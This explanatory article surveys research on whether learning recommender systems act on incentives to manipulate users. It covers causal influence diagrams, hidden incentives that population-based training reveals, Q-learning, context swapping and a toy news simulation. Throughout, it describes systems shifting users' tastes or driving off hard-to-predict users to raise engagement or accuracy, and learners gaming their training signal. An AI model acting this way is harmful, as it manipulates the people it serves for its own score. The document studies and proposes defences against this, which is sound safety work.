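# Simulation tests of whether learning recommender systems act on predicted incentives to manipulate users

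## Recommender systems and the incentive that causal analysis predicts

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts in a Twitter (now X) feed or a row of films on Netflix. Most of these systems learn from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, and the usual measure of success is engagement, meaning clicks, likes or viewing time. A system can raise engagement by getting better at finding what a user already likes or, in principle, by changing what the user likes. It has a manipulation incentive if changing the user's tastes would yield a higher score. The term describes how the scoring works and does not imply that the software has intentions or awareness.

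From 2019 on, researchers built small simulations, with invented users whose tastes shift in known ways, to test whether learning recommender systems act on the incentive to manipulate users. The experiments rely on theory that uses causal graphs to work out when this incentive can exist. That depends on how the recommender learns, which varies between systems.

### Three ways to train a recommender

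The simplest method is click prediction. Engineers fit a model to a log of users, the items they were shown and whether they clicked, so that it estimates the chance of a click for any pairing of user and item. The recommender then shows each user the items with the highest estimates. Training reduces the error of these estimates, usually on the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging population. Under that assumption, a recommendation has no later effects for the model to learn about. Real logs break the assumption, because what a site shows this month influences who visits next month and what they click on. The model will then adjust to the changed users, but its training does not reward it for changing them.

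A contextual bandit treats each recommendation as a one-step decision in which it observes the user, picks an item and collects the reward. Because it observes rewards only for the items it shows, it has to divide its choices between items that already look good and items about which it has little data. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) gives LinUCB as an example. LinUCB uses a linear formula to estimate each item's reward, which is an immediate click on that item. It then adds a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate and shows the item with the highest total.

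Reinforcement learning (RL) removes the one-step limit. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the usual set-up as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function (the probability of each next state after each action) and a discount factor, γ. In a news feed the state might hold counts of recent clicks in several categories over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is an item or a bundle of items, and the reward is some measure of engagement. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible. If y₁, y₂ and so on stand for the engagement at each step, the sum, as *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) writes it for an engagement-maximising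 algorithm, is

y₁ + γy₂ + γ²y₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹y_T

With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 of a click today, and with γ = 0 it is worth nothing. A learner is myopic if it gets credit only for immediate reward, either because γ is zero or because its designers built it as a bandit.

In a small example with invented numbers, a recommender shows a user two posts in a row. The first is either a bland post, which the user clicks with probability 0.5, or an inflammatory one, which the user clicks with probability 0.4. The second is always a partisan political post. The user clicks it with probability 0.5 after the bland post, but the inflammatory post turns the user into a partisan, who clicks it with probability 0.8. A bandit compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the bland post. A reinforcement learner with discount factor γ compares 0.5 + 0.5γ with 0.4 + 0.8γ and shows the inflammatory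 post if γ is above one third. The two systems differ only in whether the second click counts towards the choice of the first post.

### Russell's argument

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell brought this worry to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms, he wrote, typically maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items shown. He argued that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. A system can more easily find items that a predictable user will click on, and Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. On his account, the algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind. Among the consequences, he listed the resurgence of fascism and, potentially,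 the end of the European Union and NATO.

The passage combines a claim about incentives with a claim about behaviour. It may well be true that more predictable users yield more clicks. But the passage also claims that deployed systems have learned to make users more predictable, at a scale that affects world politics, and it gives no measurements for this. A sceptic can accept that the incentive exists and still doubt that systems have acted on it. Changing a person's tastes is hard, and a system might gain far less by doing so than by matching the tastes the person already has. Extreme posts may also win clicks on the day they appear. If so, a myopic recommender would show many of them too, and a polarised audience would not be evidence that any system had learned to polarise.

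Russell wrote in an endnote that a simple supervised learner may not have this effect unless a company runs A/B tests on it, comparing rival versions on different groups of users. Bandits and reinforcement learners, he wrote, will have it if they represent the user's state or the history of interactions. This seems too strong for bandits. The bandit in the example above would still pick the bland post even with a complete record of the user, because its reward depends only on the first click. The point about A/B testing is more interesting because a test can run for weeks, long enough for changes in the users to affect the scores, even if each version only predicts clicks.

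### Reading an incentive off a graph

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offered a way to check such claims against the structure of a system. Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows stand for direct causal influence and no chain of arrows loops back on itself. It has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what it maximises, and structure nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision marks information available at the time of choosing, and no arrow leaves a utility node. The two-post example comes out like this:

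first post → first click

first post → changed preference → second click

The first post is the decision node. Both clicks are utility nodes, assuming a reinforcement learner that counts them equally (γ = 1). The preference is a structure node between the decision and one of the utility nodes.

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. The formal definition compares two quantities. Take an optimal policy and work out its expected utility. Then work it out again with the decision left as it was, except that one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the two results differ for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols the condition is

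E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

where both expectations are taken under the optimal policy, pa is the information available at the decision, and U_{X_d} is the utility when only X responds to the switch to d. In the example the optimal choice is the inflammatory post, worth 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks. Had the user seen that post but kept the preferences that go with the bland one, the total would have been 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. So 0.3 of a click reaches the score by way of the changed preference, and the incentive exists.

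Checking this in practice would require knowing every probability in the environment, but the main result of Everitt and colleagues answers part of the question from the graph alone. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so the two quantities are equal. When the path exists, some choice of functions and probabilities for the graph makes the quantities differ. The restriction to one decision still covers click prediction, bandits, and reinforcement learning with the choice of a whole policy as the single decision.

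A control incentive requires both that the agent's action can affect a variable and that the variable affects the agent's reward. An earlier definition counted any variable that an agent would gain by setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it cannot cause this. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, the user's original opinions affect clicks, but recommendations cannot change those opinions, so the graph admits no control incentive on them. The graph does admit one on the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts, because they lie on a path from posts to clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans later drew a similar path for news recommenders that use reinforcement learning, with the user's opinions as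 a hidden variable.

The word "admits" carries a good deal of weight in the theorem. A path means that some set of numbers consistent with the graph produces an incentive. It does not mean that the actual numbers do. Keep the two-post graph exactly as it is and vary only the probability that a partisan user clicks on the second post:

| Partisan's click probability | Total after bland post | Total after inflammatory post | Best first post | Total if only the preference switched | Control incentive on preference? |
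|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | inflammatory | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.95 | bland | 1.05 | yes |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | bland | 1.00 | no |

In the last row, partisans are no more likely to click than anyone else, so the incentive disappears even though the path remains. In the middle row, partisans are slightly more likely to click, which meets the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive. But the inflammatory post lowers the chance of a first click by more than it raises the chance of a second, so the optimal policy does not manipulate the user. Predicting manipulation from a diagram therefore requires checking both that the incentive exists and that acting on it increases total expected clicks.

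Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the graph must already know what causes what. The absence of a path is a firmer finding than its presence, since it rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are. *MONA* (2025) includes a theorem that applies the same criterion to training methods. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained myopically, one step at a time, has one only over the immediate state and its rewards. For the two-post recommender, myopic training amounts to removing the second click from the utility nodes. The inflammatory post would still change the user's preference, but the changed preference would no longer lead to any reward.

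### Paying for clicks by a frozen user

Myopia removes the incentive, but it also stops the system from planning for anything good that takes more than one step. Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign that preserves long-term planning. It rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of the clicks that occur. In the diagram, the posts and the model both point to predicted clicks. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but there is no longer an arrow from those opinions to the reward, so the path from posts to reward through opinions is gone. The control incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the system still has reason to deliver what the user wants.

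In the two-post example, this design models the user as they were at the start, when they would click on the partisan post with probability 0.5. The bland post therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the inflammatory one 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The score leaves out the 0.3 expected clicks gained by making the user a partisan, so the best choice changes from the inflammatory post to the bland one.

This approach depends on the model really being frozen, so that it predicts whether the original user would click. A model fitted to ordinary logs may not do this, because some of the logged clicks come from people whose opinions earlier posts had already altered. Its predictions would then bring the effect of manipulation back into the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone. This is easy to arrange in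 a simulation but much harder on a real platform, where every user has a history of recommendations. The platform's operators would also have to decide when to update the model for users whose tastes have changed for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

The design also does not keep preferences constant. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, distinguish an agent with no incentive to control a variable from one that tries to keep it constant. They generalise the frozen-preference idea into a training objective that counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths, and they note that the resulting policy may still shift preferences systematically as a side effect. In the example, if the inflammatory post had a first-click probability of 0.6, the frozen-preference recommender would show it to get that click, and the user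 would still become a partisan. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (auto-induced shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs), think a system with no incentive to change preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, since people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

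### Present, revealed and pursued

A causal influence diagram is a tool for predicting the behaviour of an agent that is, as Carey and colleagues put it, "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Trained systems can fall short of that for different reasons, and Krueger and colleagues define terms that distinguish them. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

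In their example, a recommender can score better by driving some users away if some types of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm can hide this incentive because it doesn't account for how its choices affect who stays. An algorithm that does account for this may still not act on the incentive, because it may be too hard to learn which items drive users away, or because another strategy may raise its score more.

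This use of "present" differs from the instrumental control incentive in two ways. First, in the middle row of the table, a control incentive on the preference exists, but the incentive to show the inflammatory post is absent in Krueger and colleagues' sense because showing it lowers the total. Second, if the diagram's utility nodes represent what the training procedure credits, a myopic learner has no control incentive over later preferences. Krueger and colleagues instead call the incentive present and hidden, because the score over time would still rise if the learner changed its users, regardless of what training credits. This wording matters for the experiments because a change to the training procedure can reveal an incentive that was already present.

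Some of these terms are easier to test than others. In a simulation, the researcher wrote the users' behaviour, so they can calculate whether an incentive is present by checking whether changing users would increase the learner's reward. They can also observe directly whether a learner pursues the incentive. It is harder to test whether the incentive is revealed, because that depends on what the learner would do with unlimited capacity and training. If a learner reliably pursues the incentive, the incentive was revealed. If it does not, the incentive may have been hidden, or the network may have been too small, the training too short or the run unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore use "unit tests", environments so simple that they can be confident a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it. A null result in such a test is evidence that the incentive was hidden. In a large simulation,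 and even more so on a live platform, a null result could instead be due to the learner's limitations.

A positive result can mislead as well, because a system may shift its users' preferences as a side effect of maximizing immediate clicks. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to distinguish accidental shifts from intended ones. It defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. For the two-post recommender, the test is to lower the partisan's click probability from 0.8 to 0.5, retrain from scratch, and check whether the system stops showing the inflammatory post. If it still shows the post, the post's effect on preferences was not the reason.

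Retraining is essential to this definition because a policy with fixed parameters generally cannot adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent and, in most cases, do not count the frozen policy as one. So to find out whether a recommender acts on a manipulation incentive, researchers have to study how it was trained, and ideally train it several times in worlds that differ in only one respect. With simulated users, they can create such worlds by editing one number.

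## The first tests, 2019 to 2020: an outer training loop reveals a hidden incentive

The unit tests of Krueger and colleagues are small problems with no users or news. A learner can do well at them either by doing the intended task or by giving up some performance now for easier inputs later. A myopic learner should stick to the intended task. Krueger and colleagues asked whether it still does when engineers wrap a standard tuning procedure around it without changing the learner or how it is scored.

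Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented the idea in 2019 in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, with Shane Legg as a fourth author. They warned that meta-learning, the use of machine learning to tune machine learning, can "create a hidden incentive" for a learner to change its own inputs. By 2020 they wrote that it reveals an incentive instead. A 2019 Talks.cam notice for a Cambridge reading group on the workshop paper gave the example of a system that predicts when someone wants coffee. The system learns that they drink it in the morning, then learns to wake them when they try to sleep in, because that makes its prediction more accurate.

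### Population-based training

Neural networks have settings that ordinary training does not adjust, known as hyperparameters. One of them is the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the network makes after each error. Engineers traditionally found good values by running the whole training many times. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to tune them within a single run. Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners in parallel, each with its own parameters (the numbers that ordinary training adjusts) and its own hyperparameters. Every learner goes through the same cycle:

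1. Step: the learner makes an ordinary training update, using its current hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate: the system measures the learner's performance.
3. Ready: once enough updates have passed, the learner becomes eligible for comparison with the others. The number of updates between comparisons is the interval, T.
4. Exploit: a learner that ranks in the bottom 20% copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a learner drawn at random from the top 20%.
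5. Explore: it multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and goes back to ordinary training.

The updates are the inner loop, and the ranking, copying and perturbing are the outer loop. In the version Krueger and colleagues describe, the perturbing step changes every learner's hyperparameters, including those of learners that copied nothing.

The outer loop's performance measure can differ from the quantity that the inner loop improves. Jaderberg and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which two learners try to maximise 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²) but can only follow the slope of a substitute function. One learner's substitute ignores θ₁ and the other's ignores θ₀. Both start at 0.9 on each coordinate and can bring only one coordinate to zero, so when trained separately they both stop at a score of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the better one every four updates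 and slightly changes its direction, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying. The outer loop optimised a quantity that neither learner could fully improve alone, and the unit tests look for the same effect where it is unwanted.

Krueger and colleagues chose PBT because its outer loop has an unusual amount of control. Many tuning methods only choose hyperparameters. PBT also copies the parameters many times in one run, so it can select directly for behaviour that changes the environment.

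### The prediction test

The first environment is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, which the environment draws from normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden switch, s, is 1, and zero when s is 0. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, s becomes 0 for the next step. Otherwise it becomes 1.

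The learner's loss is its squared error. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the predictions, the expected loss at one step, summed over the two targets, is

ŷ₁² + sσ² + ŷ₂² + 1

The best prediction for the current step is zero for both targets, whatever the position of the switch. But a learner that always predicts zero leaves the switch at 1 and has a loss of σ² + 1 per step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its squared error on that target and removes the σ² error on the other target at the next step. Its loss settles at about 1.25 per step, which is lower than σ² + 1 whenever σ² is above 0.25. With σ² = 1, the loss falls from 2 to 1.25.

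Ordinary training cannot find this trade-off. The inner loop uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction in the direction that reduces the current error. The slope of the expected loss with respect to ŷ₂ is 2ŷ₂, so the updates move ŷ₂ towards zero on average. The reduction in error on y₁ comes one step later, so it is not part of that slope. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update removes about 2% of ŷ₂ on average, and a prediction that starts at 0.6 drops below 0.5 after about ten updates.

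For the runs with meta-learning, Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT) to tune the learning rate and scored each learner by its inner-loop loss on the final step of the interval. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂.

### The prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Krueger and colleagues turned this into a problem for one learner by replacing the other player with the learner's own previous action. The rewards are:

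| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the current step, but it puts the learner in the top row for the next step, where the reward is 1 lower. A learner that always cooperates stays in the bottom right cell and averages 0, while one that always defects stays in the top left cell and averages −1/2. A reinforcement learner with discount factor γ should cooperate if γ is above 1/2, because it gives up 1/2 now to gain 1 at the next step.

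The names are confusing because the learner passes the test by mostly defecting, which is what the designers want. Defecting corresponds to a recommender showing the item most likely to be clicked now, while cooperating corresponds to giving up some clicks to make its future audience more profitable.

The learner cannot observe its previous action. Its policy is a single number, θ, which a function converts into q, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, which makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that follows it. They set γ to zero, so only the immediate reward counted. Given the game's rewards, each update moves θ towards defection by an average of the learning rate times q(1 − q)/2. The previous action does not affect this average because it adds the same amount to the reward for both choices.

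### Plain learners pass, and tuned ones often fail

Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With PBT, they often failed, especially with large populations and short intervals. In the prediction test they pushed ŷ₂ up, and in the prisoner's dilemma they learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues had changed only the procedure for tuning the learning rate, not the loss or the rewards.

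The experimenters had expected both patterns. A short interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to act, and a large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner with good long-term performance, which selection can then copy. They drew the starting values of θ from a standard normal distribution, so about 23 learners in a population of 1,000 will begin with at least an 88% chance of cooperating. A population of 10 will contain at least one such learner only about a fifth of the time.

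The interval matters because the inner loop works against the outer one. By the formula above, a learner's cooperation rate will fall from 88% to 50% after roughly 2,250 steps on average if its learning rate is 0.01, and after a little over 20 steps if it is 1.0. These are the lowest and highest learning rates that Krueger and colleagues used. If the outer loop copies the learner before then, its cooperation survives in another learner, but if the interval is much longer, there will be no cooperators left to copy.

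The settings in which PBT failed the tests therefore look rather far from normal practice. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 for reinforcement learning, with intervals of 1 to 10 million steps. PBT is still popular, and in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) treated a million steps as the conventional interval and used 32 agents. With an interval that long, every learner in the prisoner's dilemma test would have learned to defect well before it ended.

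But the tests also make it hard for the outer loop to produce cooperation, because the inner loop trains against it at every step. Krueger and colleagues set β, the immediate effect of cooperating on reward, to −1/2 in the main experiments, and ran baselines with β at zero or above. When β is zero, cooperating doesn't change the immediate reward, so the inner loop favours neither choice and a long interval no longer eliminates the cooperators. A recommender would be in this position if an inflammatory post and a bland one were equally likely to get a click today, but only the inflammatory one made later clicks more likely. Selection over long periods could then favour the inflammatory post without ordinary training working against it.

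In the unit tests, frequent selection produces the less short-sighted behaviour, although Doulazmi and colleagues found that it makes PBT greedy, keeping learners that are ahead early on and discarding ones that would have done better in the end. The findings are compatible because PBT is greedy about how much a learner will improve with more training, while the unit tests are about how a learner's actions change its environment. Those changes affect reward one step later, soon enough for even very frequent selection to favour them. Doulazmi and colleagues also found that populations improve performance without tuning any hyperparameters, because the outer loop copies learners that were lucky. This supports the view that copying parameters is enough to spread a behaviour that the inner loop would not have taught.

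### How one step of reward can favour the long term

PBT made learners cooperate even with an interval of one step. This is surprising because the outer loop then ranks learners by a single reward, and defecting gives a higher reward on any single step. A longer horizon in the outer loop than in the inner loop therefore cannot explain the cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues attribute it to a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it finds itself in. Suppose a learner's probability of cooperating was p′ at the previous step and is p now. From the table of rewards, its expected reward is

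p′ − p/2 − 1/2

REINFORCE varies p while p′ stays fixed, because the previous step is over, so the expected reward falls by half a point as p goes from 0 to 1. PBT compares different learners. A learner that is likely to cooperate now was almost certainly likely to cooperate one step ago, because its parameter has hardly changed. Its p′ is therefore close to p, and its expected reward is about (p − 1)/2, which rises by half a point as p goes from 0 to 1. The same one-step reward therefore favours defection when it is used to update a learner, but favours cooperation when it is used to choose between learners. The prediction test works in the same way, because a learner whose ŷ₂ is above 0.5 now probably had ŷ₂ above 0.5 one step earlier, which makes its y₁ easy to predict.

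To show this happening step by step, Krueger and colleagues take five learners with no inner loop and an interval of one. After each step, the lowest scorer copies the highest. All five have been cooperating and earning 0 when one of them, A₁, switches to defection. They trace two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. The table below continues under the same rules, assuming that each environment keeps its own record of the last action when a learner is overwritten:

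| Step | A₁ | A₂ | A₃, A₄, A₅ | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | A₂ copies A₁ |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A₁ copies A₂ |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A₁ copies A₃ |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A₁ copies A₃ |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A₂ copies A₃ |
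| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | A₂ copies A₃ |
| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | no difference to copy |

A defector does well for one step, while it still benefits from its earlier cooperation (or from that of the learner it replaced). It then drops below the cooperators, and selection removes it within a few steps. The pattern therefore does not literally repeat. Defection reaches two learners and then dies out, which supports Krueger and colleagues' conclusion from the example that PBT can keep cooperation going.

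The example does not explain how cooperation gets started. If all five learners were defecting and one switched to cooperation, it would earn −1 on its first step, rank last and copy a defector. In the experiments, though, about half the learners start more likely to cooperate than to defect. Selection can therefore favor cooperators from the beginning, since an established cooperator earns 0 and an established defector earns −1/2.

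### An outer loop that adds up rewards

PBT with a longer interval might still reveal the incentive in the more obvious way, because an action's later effects would have time to show up in the score. To examine this separately, Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment that used REINFORCE instead of PBT as the outer loop. REINFORCE adjusted the learners' parameters to increase the sum of the rewards over the last T steps.

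Each act of cooperation lowers the learner's reward by 1/2 immediately and raises it by 1 at the next step. Over an interval of T steps, the last gain comes after the interval ends, so a learner that always cooperates loses T/2 and gains T − 1. Its net gain over always defecting is T/2 − 1, which is −1/2 for an interval of one step, zero for two steps and 4 for ten. Consistent with this, Krueger and colleagues found non-myopic behaviour only with intervals longer than one step. At T = 1, the outer loop had the same short horizon as the inner one, and unlike PBT it did not compare learners with each other, so it could not benefit from the correlation between a learner's policy and its past.

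They conclude that a sufficiently powerful outer loop can expose the incentive, even if it is not PBT. For recommenders, the closest parallel is the long A/B test that Russell raised in his endnote, which also adds up results over a period. The control still covers only one toy problem, in which the delayed reward arrives after a single step and is twice the immediate reward given up to get it.

### Q-learning without any outer loop

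Krueger and colleagues also looked for an algorithm that could fail through correlation alone. They chose Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is (its Q-value). Since the learner cannot observe its previous action and γ is zero, it keeps only two estimates, one for each action. Each is the average of all the rewards that have followed that action so far. The learner picks at random one time in ten and otherwise picks the action with the higher estimate, so it takes that action 95% of the time.

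If the previous action were equally likely to have been cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. Krueger and colleagues argue that the previous action usually matches the current one, so the estimates give more weight to the mutual defection and mutual cooperation cells of the table. This would not happen with a fixed policy, because the learner would make each choice independently. Even if it cooperated 95% of the time, its previous action would be just as likely to have been cooperation when it defects as when it cooperates, and defecting would show its full advantage of 1/2.

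The correlation appears when the learner averages over periods in which it followed different policies. Most of its experience of cooperating comes from periods when it was mostly cooperating, and most of its experience of defecting comes from periods when it was mostly defecting. Ignoring the moments of transition, the average rewards work out like this:

| Period | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
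|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both, if 15 steps in 16 fall in cooperating periods | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in each kind of period, but the advantage disappears when the data are combined, an example of Simpson's paradox. The effect tends to sustain itself. If the learner's estimate for defecting rises above its estimate for cooperating, it begins to defect, receives a series of poor rewards, and the estimate for defecting falls again.

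In 10 of 30 runs, the learners cooperated most of the time, and both estimates hovered around −0.07. In the other 20, they learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the figures in the middle row. The cooperative runs are consistent with the same arithmetic. A learner that cooperates for a share c of its steps earns (c − 1)/2 on average, and if its two estimates are equal, both must equal that average. An estimate of −0.07 implies that it cooperates about 86% of the time. The rate was around 80 to 90% in the failing runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted in detail. The behaviour persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last indefinitely.

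The failures depended on starting conditions that Krueger and colleagues set by hand. They gave each learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −1/2, and set the initial state to cooperation. Without such a start, the learners always ended up defecting. The result therefore shows that a nominally myopic algorithm can settle into non-myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

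Economists have since studied the same mechanism between two learners. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, had two Q-learning algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player starts with two dollars and may put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money (defecting), but the algorithms cooperated for much of the time when g was large. They had no memory of past play, so neither could punish the other for defecting. Each learned the value of cooperating while the other was mostly cooperating, and the value of defecting while the other was mostly defecting. The two estimates reached the same value, and play moved in mainly cooperative cycles.

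Banchio and Mantegazza also derived when this can happen, assuming that both players start with identical estimates and that learning is slow enough to treat as continuous. If the players explore at a rate above 1 − √((2 − g)/g), they always end up defecting. Below that rate, some initial estimates lead to cooperation and others do not. The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so the result also applies to fully myopic learners.

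A learner's past self behaves much like a twin with the same estimates if those estimates change slowly, so the formula gives a rough guide to the control of Krueger and colleagues. Cooperating in their game sacrifices half as much reward as it brings, which corresponds to g = 4/3 and a critical exploration rate of about 29%. They used 10%, so under the theory cooperation is possible in their setting and depends on the starting point, as they found. The comparison is inexact because Banchio and Mantegazza update their estimates at a constant rate, whereas Krueger and colleagues take a simple average. Banchio and Mantegazza also show that the trap disappears for algorithms that update the estimates for all actions at the same speed, however rarely they choose each one.

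### Context swapping

Each of these failures requires a learner to return to an environment that it has changed. To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which trains N learners in parallel in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. After a learner acts and receives its reward, another learner inherits the environment it changed. If N is larger than the interval, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop next acts.

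In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward now depends on the previous action of a different learner. A cooperator still loses 1/2, but the return of 1 goes to whichever learner takes its place. Cooperating raises a competitor's score and lowers the cooperator's relative position, so PBT's selection now favors defection, as the inner loop does. The incentive remains in the environment, where every learner would still score higher if all cooperated. The method only prevents a learner from benefiting from its own cooperation.

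Context swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour to near the level of the plain learners in both unit tests. It also worked when REINFORCE was the outer loop. With Q-learning, no run ended in majority cooperation, even from the hand-set start that had produced 10 failures in 30 runs.

The exception was PBT with a small population and a short interval. With 10 learners and an interval of one, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time, though significantly less than without swapping. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception. One possible cause is that the population loses its variety. PBT overwrites two of the 10 learners after every step on the basis of one noisy reward, so all of them could soon be copies of the same ancestor. If that ancestor happened to cooperate, there would be no defectors left to select, and each learner would inherit its environment from a near-identical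 copy. Jaderberg and colleagues found that PBT gives more variable and sometimes poorer results with populations of 10 or fewer, and Doulazmi and colleagues describe a collapse in diversity when selection is too frequent. Neither group examined context swapping, so this explanation remains a guess.

Context swapping assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect each other and stay similar enough for one policy to suit them all. Both assumptions hold by design in the unit tests, where one bit records an environment's entire history. A population of users has a much longer memory, and copies that start out identical drift apart as different learners act on them. Krueger and colleagues ran into this problem in their simulated news recommender, where context swapping did little to reduce the shift in users.

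## The 2020 news recommendation simulation: selection among recommenders speeds up drift in users

In Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, PBT had led myopic learners to give up present performance for later gains. Those tests didn't include users, so the researchers also built a toy news service in which a recommender's choices alter who visits and what the visitors like. They used it to test whether PBT also makes recommenders change their users more than ordinary training does.

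### Ten types of user, ten types of article

Two sets of numbers describe the audience at any moment. Each user type has a loyalty, g, which governs how often people of that type visit. Each pairing of a user type with an article type has an interest, W, so there are 100 interests in all. A step runs as follows:

1. A visitor arrives. The visitor's type, x, is a random draw that favours the more loyal types.
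2. The recommender observes the type and puts an article of one type, ŷ, in the top position.
3. The visitor clicks on an article of type y. This is a second random draw, which favours the article types that interest the visitor most, and y may differ from ŷ.
4. The loyalty and interests of type x change in response to the top article.

Both draws use the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total. The changes in the last step are

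g_x ← g_x + 0.03 × W_{x,ŷ}

W_{x,ŷ} ← W_{x,ŷ} + 0.003

After the second update, the simulation divides all ten interests of type x by a common factor so that their squares add up to one. Each of the other nine user types stays the same until it visits.

The loyalty update produces covariate shift, a change in which users are present. It represents self-selection, as when an outlet that runs inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates. The interest update produces concept shift, a change in what a given user likes. Krueger and colleagues based it on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. They also assume that someone who believes a story more will be more interested in similar stories.

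A type loses loyalty when its interest in the top article is negative. An interest of −0.2, for example, lowers loyalty by 0.006. But interest in the top article always goes up. A recommender can therefore improve its accuracy in two ways besides learning what its users like. It can show a type the same topic until that type becomes easy to predict, or it can show the hard-to-predict types things they dislike until they stop coming.

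### What the published rates do to a user

Suppose a user type begins with equal interest in all ten article types. Each interest is 1/√10, or 0.316, because the squares of the interests add up to one. When the recommender puts a sports story at the top for a visitor of this type, the type's loyalty rises by 0.03 × 0.316, or about 0.0095. If all ten user types were equally loyal before, this type's share of visits rises from 10% to 10.09%.

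Interest in sport rises from 0.3162 to 0.3192. Dividing by the common factor of about 1.001 reduces it to 0.3189 and lowers each of the other nine interests to 0.3159. Under the softmax rule, the chance that the type's next visitor clicks on sport rises from 10% to 10.03%.

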